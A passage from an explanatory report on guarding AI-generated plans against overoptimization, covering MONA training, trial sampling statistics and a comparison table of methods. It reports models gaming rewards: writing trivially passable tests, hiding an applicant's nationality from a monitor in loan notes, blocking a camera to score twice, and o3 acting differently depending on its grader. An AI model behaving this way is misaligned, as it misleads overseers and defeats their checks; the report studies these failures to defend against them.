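immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next, and later rewards don't count towards the step. In the hospital example, the March change would earn credit only if a panel thought in March that moving the clock would help. The panel doesn't have to recognise it as a trick. It is enough that the change looks pointless.

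Farquhar and colleagues prove that this method removes the system's incentive to influence later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer, so the method doesn't protect against a single step that deceives the overseer, such as a flattering answer. A system could also still carry out multi-step exploits for reasons unrelated to this training.

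The MONA paper reports tests of the method in three small settings. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass, so the model earned high rewards for poor code. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did much better on separate high-quality tests. In a loan-approval task, ordinary training taught the model to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes, where a monitor would not notice it, and then use it in the final decision. MONA prevented this.

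The third setting is a small grid, monitored by a camera, where an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with another box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original study's published data that agents with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. Agents trained with MONA exploited the camera 0 percent of the time and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

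That result relied on an overseer that knew exactly which moves were useful. Heath replaced the overseer with classifiers trained to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to the exploit. The best version showed no exploitation, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, which probably explains much of the failure. The lack of exploitation is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance of discovering the camera exploit.

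Even when MONA works, the system will not learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would have withheld approval, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned the move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm.

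Whether MONA would help the health authority depends largely on what counts as a step. If the generator writes a complete plan and receives one score for it, the whole plan is a single step and MONA changes nothing. MONA could help if the generator first proposed the criteria for judging plans and then wrote a plan to meet them, much as the language model wrote its own tests. It could also help with a system that carries out a plan month by month.

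### Trying out a random sample

The authority can also try some plans on a small scale before it commits to one. A trial replaces the evaluator's prediction with a result, provided that the authority measures the actual outcome. If it recorded only official waiting times, the plan to start the clock later would appear to succeed.

If the authority wants to learn how far to trust the scores in general, it should try plans chosen at random from everything the generator wrote. In the model with equal spreads of value and error and no flawed plans, twenty such trials, each measuring the outcome exactly, would estimate the shrinkage factor of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.11.

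If one plan in 10,000 has the rare flaw, the same twenty trials, drawn at random, would have a 0.2 percent chance of including a flawed plan. The authority should look for such flaws among the plans that its method would choose. Twenty trials drawn from the top 1 percent would include a flawed plan about 18 percent of the time. If the generator had learned the exploit and used it in one in ten of all its plans, even a random sample of twenty would include a flawed plan 88 percent of the time. Twenty trials without a failure show only that, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 14 percent of the plans in the group sampled are flawed.

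Choosing the plan with the best trial result reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so the authority should run a second trial of that plan before it budgets for that result.

Trials are slow and put patients at risk, and some harms appear only after the trial is over. A three-month trial of longer shifts might end before any nurses resign. Other effects appear only when every hospital adopts the plan, for example if they all try to hire from the same small pool of nurses. Testing a written plan doesn't change it, but an AI system that carries out the plan might behave differently during a trial, just as o3's behavior varied with its beliefs about its grader.

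Trials can also conflict with MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step exploits can return when approval depends on results. The authority can use trial results to choose between plans or to audit its evaluator, but if it trains the generator on them, it again rewards early steps for the figures that follow.

### Methods and effects compared

| Method | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Main cost |
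|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | Little help: chosen plans still overrated | Helps if misjudged plans are rare | Helps only if such plans are rarer than q | Fails once the generator often writes the exploit | Many more plans to score |
| Tuned or soft best-of-n | Little help: limits selection, not noise | Helps if the calibration set includes the flaw | Helps if calibration uses real outcomes | Needs recalibration when the generator changes | True values for calibration |
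| Jury or pessimistic ensemble | Helps as far as errors are independent | Helps if judges have different blind spots | No help if all rely on the same indicator | Helps until the generator learns shared preferences | Several evaluations per plan |
| Pass/fail checker | Some bad plans pass by luck | More samples don't increase the risk | Helps only if a rule covers the outcome | Blocks exploits that break a rule | Good plans rejected; rules to write |
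| MONA | No help | Partial: favours steps the overseer understands | Helps against tricks that need several steps | Helps against multi-step exploits only | Loss of good but puzzling strategies |
| Trial execution | Helps, if the winner gets a second trial | Helps if the harm appears during the trial | Helps if the trial measures the outcome | Helps unless the system behaves differently in trials | Time, money and risk to patients |
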